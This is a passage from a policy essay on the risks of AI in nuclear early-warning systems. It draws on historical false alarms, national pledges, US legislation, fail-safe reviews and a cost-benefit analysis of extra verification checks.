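Each item of information should carry a record of where it came from, whether AI helped produce it and whether it is part of a test. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, wants US leaders to require explicit disclosure of any generative AI used in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a label might have led officials to question the 2026 report about the Chinese ship before they prepared to board the ship.

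A simulator that produces sensor test data should label each simulated missile as it creates it, and no later equipment should be able to remove the label. On 6 March 1980, a switch in the wrong position sent out test data from an Australian ground station as real. If the same switch had controlled the label, the label would have been wrong too. With a label from the simulator, the command posts' computers could have displayed the data as a test, whatever the position of the switch. This wouldn't stop spoofing, because a forger would leave the label out.

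The display should also show uncertainty and any disagreement between sensors. During the Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979, a confidence percentage would probably have made things worse, because the system had already rated the false alarm "high confidence". A list of the other radars covering the same stretch of sea, and whether they had detected anything, would have been much more useful.

### Stopping an alarm and limiting its effects

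Operators need the authority to declare an AI system unreliable and rely on their other equipment. On 6 June 1980, SAC started its bombers' engines because of a display that had shown false attacks three days earlier. If the duty officer had been free to disregard that display and use the direct feeds, he could probably have left the engines off. Officers who shut down a faulty AI would have to tell the other command posts why, so that nobody mistook the outage for a sign of attack.

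A cancellation should travel as fast as the alarm. In Hawaii in 2018, a correction written and approved in advance could have reached phones within a few minutes instead of 38. AI could make this harder, because software can copy an alarm into summaries and briefings within seconds. The system would need to record where each alarm had gone so that the cancellation could be sent to the same places.

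Crews should also train with a machine that is sometimes wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 might have waited if it had practiced with false targets. In Tao's experiment, people were much less likely to follow the AI's bad advice once they had seen it make a mistake. The training has to include plenty of correct alarms, or crews may learn to ignore real ones.

Early precautions should be easy to reverse. A rule against precautions that take hours to undo would have kept the Pacific Command's airborne command post on the ground during the false warning of 3 June 1980. The rule would not have prevented the warning, and it would have left the aircraft more vulnerable to a real attack.

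This rule would matter more if software could start precautions by itself. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

### What have the nuclear states promised?

Governments' promises about AI have mostly concerned the launch decision. In a non-binding statement in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*).

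The most complete survey of national positions is *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The table gives the positions as of October 2025. The "Blueprint for Action", which came from a 2024 international summit on military AI, mentions human control and involvement in nuclear decisions.

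| Country | Position on AI and nuclear decisions |
|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper with Britain and France in 2022, statement with China in 2024, endorsed the Blueprint |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States in 2022, endorsed the Blueprint |
| China | Statement with the United States in 2024 |
| Pakistan | Endorsed the Blueprint |
| Russia | No clear official position |
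| India | No clear official position, though retired military analysts favor human oversight |
| Israel and North Korea | No clear official position |

In December 2024, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces said that replacing a human with AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the military had not yet fully studied the technology. He was judging AI's present abilities, so this view could change as AI improves. Russia has also argued that it is too early to discuss rules for AI when countries don't share an understanding of it.

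Some countries without nuclear weapons object to the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In private meetings, their officials worried that stressing human control might make a human decision to use these weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, this is why the United States left the principle out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

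### US law and policy

Section 1638 of the US defense act for fiscal year 2025 sets a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the text, which lists "the validation of communications from command authorities" among those safeguards. That wording should cover AI that helps check whether a launch order is genuine. The text also requires "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

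The section's title in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, calls it a "Sense of Congress", which usually expresses an opinion without creating an enforceable duty. The section also leaves room for AI in early warning, according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defense act with stricter rules for AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Systems covered by the draft would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and a way to take manual control. The Pentagon would also keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. NORAD had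 no such record of its computer errors before June 1980.

The draft doesn't include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. It also relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds. In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust safeguards in the act.

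The Pentagon's directive on autonomy, 3000.09, applies to weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that only interprets warning data. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. However, he was discussing autonomous weapons and missile defense rather than warning systems.

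There may still be time to write rules for AI in warning systems before its use spreads. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) describes AI in nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

### Why isn't human control of the launch enough?

People already controlled the launch decision during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, so a promise to keep that control would not have prevented any of them. If an AI system misread sunlight as missiles and a president believed the warning, the president could use the correct codes to order a launch without breaking any promise in the Biden-Xi statement.

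The 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France is broader. Like that year's US Nuclear Posture Review, it promises human control over actions "critical to informing" a decision on nuclear use. However, Su and colleagues point out that no government has fully explained which actions these are.

Shanahan is especially concerned about AI outside the nuclear command system, in ordinary intelligence and surveillance. Its output could shape a nuclear decision without leaders knowing that AI was involved. A rule that covered only the nuclear command system would not apply to this AI.

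Speed can also weaken human control. General Anthony Cotton, the head of STRATCOM, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep it subordinate to people. Higgins argues that AI should give leaders more time to decide and shouldn't necessarily make them decide faster. A faster decision would leave officers less time to expose a false alarm.

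### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent inspection of a country's nuclear systems to find ways that accidents, mistakes or unauthorized people could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Senator Sam Nunn initiated the review that the United States produced in 1992. Congress ordered another in December 2021, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*. Its reviewers covered all US nuclear systems and finished in 2024.

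In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that Nunn co-founded, proposed that every nuclear-armed state carry out reviews that cover AI. Her article, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behaved largely as their designers intended, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgment remained central.

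A large AI model has too many possible inputs to test them all, unlike a simple switch, whose states an engineer can check one by one. A new version of the model may also fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. An AI-informed review would first have to find out where AI is in use, including in intelligence work that feeds into warning. It could then replay past alarms, such as the one set off by a simulated attack in 1979, and measure how long crews took to find the error with and without the AI.

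The timing of reviews would also have to change. More than 30 years passed between the two American reviews, while companies now replace their leading AI models within months. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) calls for regular reviews. For AI, reviews after every major software change would make more sense than reviews on a fixed schedule.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that each country can conduct its own review without negotiating with anyone, which is a practical advantage over treaties. NTI and its partners have discussed the idea with experts and officials from China, India, Pakistan, France and Britain, but these discussions fall well short of a commitment by those governments to conduct reviews.

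### SIPRI's options

One option Su and colleagues offer governments is for nuclear-armed states to identify which features of AI they find destabilizing, then discuss how each could affect particular functions such as warning or targeting. This would be slow, but it would directly address the vagueness of "human control."

Governments could also set standards for testing and reviewing AI, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses, as the European Union does for civilian AI. Su and colleagues suggest adding a shutdown mechanism. Switching off the AI may be enough to make a weapon safe, but in a warning system it could leave officers unable to detect a real attack unless they had another way to read the sensors.

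States could also ban autonomous nuclear weapons, or agree on how AI-enabled forces should behave near each other, using the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea as a model. These measures might prevent a frightening encounter, but they wouldn't correct a false missile report. Dedicated hotlines and national declarations on the use of AI would be more relevant. Su and colleagues think a hotline could be particularly useful for India and Pakistan.

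### Secrecy and verification

The most obvious objection to an international agreement is that nobody could verify it. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but foreign inspectors are unlikely to get access to warning software, and engineers could change it after an inspection. Governments also have good reasons to hide the details, since an enemy who knew how a classifier worked could try to fool it.

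This is a serious problem for treaties but a much smaller one for domestic safeguards. If the United States keeps AI out of its radar path, an American false alarm becomes easier to catch whether or not Russia does the same. Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their safeguards. Auditors with security clearances could check them without publishing the design, although other countries would have little reason to trust the findings.

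### Could checking take too long?

Extra checks could delay a decision until an attack had destroyed the forces needed to retaliate. In Blair's schedule, the president has about seven minutes, so a two-minute check would take more than a quarter of that time. Some countries have much less time. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

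The earlier example of two independent sensors, which confirm ten false alarms and one real attack over a century, shows how much delay might be acceptable. Suppose leaders would launch on every confirmed alarm. An extra check would expose nine of the ten false ones, but in half of all real attacks it would take too long for the country to launch before impact. On average, the check would stop 18 mistaken launches for every retaliation it delays or prevents. It would be worth having unless failing to launch in time is more than 18 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake.

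The case for the check is weaker if leaders rightly expect an attack within the year. On average, they would then face 0.1 confirmed false alarms, and the check would prevent 0.09 mistaken launches. The check would be worthwhile only if a mistaken launch were at least 5.6 times as bad as failing to launch in time. The president in the earlier example would still want the check, because he considered a mistaken launch ten times as bad.

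Delaying a response is less dangerous for a country whose forces can survive an attack. Kimball therefore recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would also make every other safeguard easier to use. In Pakistan's case, a person cannot check a warning in 45 seconds, so safety depends on not having to decide before the missile lands.

### Would avoiding AI leave old errors in place?

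Agahi makes the best case for allowing some use of AI in warning systems. Technical failures caused several past false alarms, and AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault. It could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier missiles. Without AI, warning systems might continue to make errors that better software could catch.

How much AI helps depends on the type of error. A basic comparison between the original data and the outgoing message would have caught the false missile counts of June 1980, and NORAD later added one without AI. AI is more useful against causes that nobody has thought to write a rule for, if it has examples to learn from.

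A reasonable compromise is to let AI search for harmless explanations for an alert, such as a test, a research rocket or a failing sensor, and show officers the evidence for each. The AI would have no power to confirm or dismiss an attack. A convincing but wrong explanation could still lead officers to ignore real missiles, so they would need the raw data here too.
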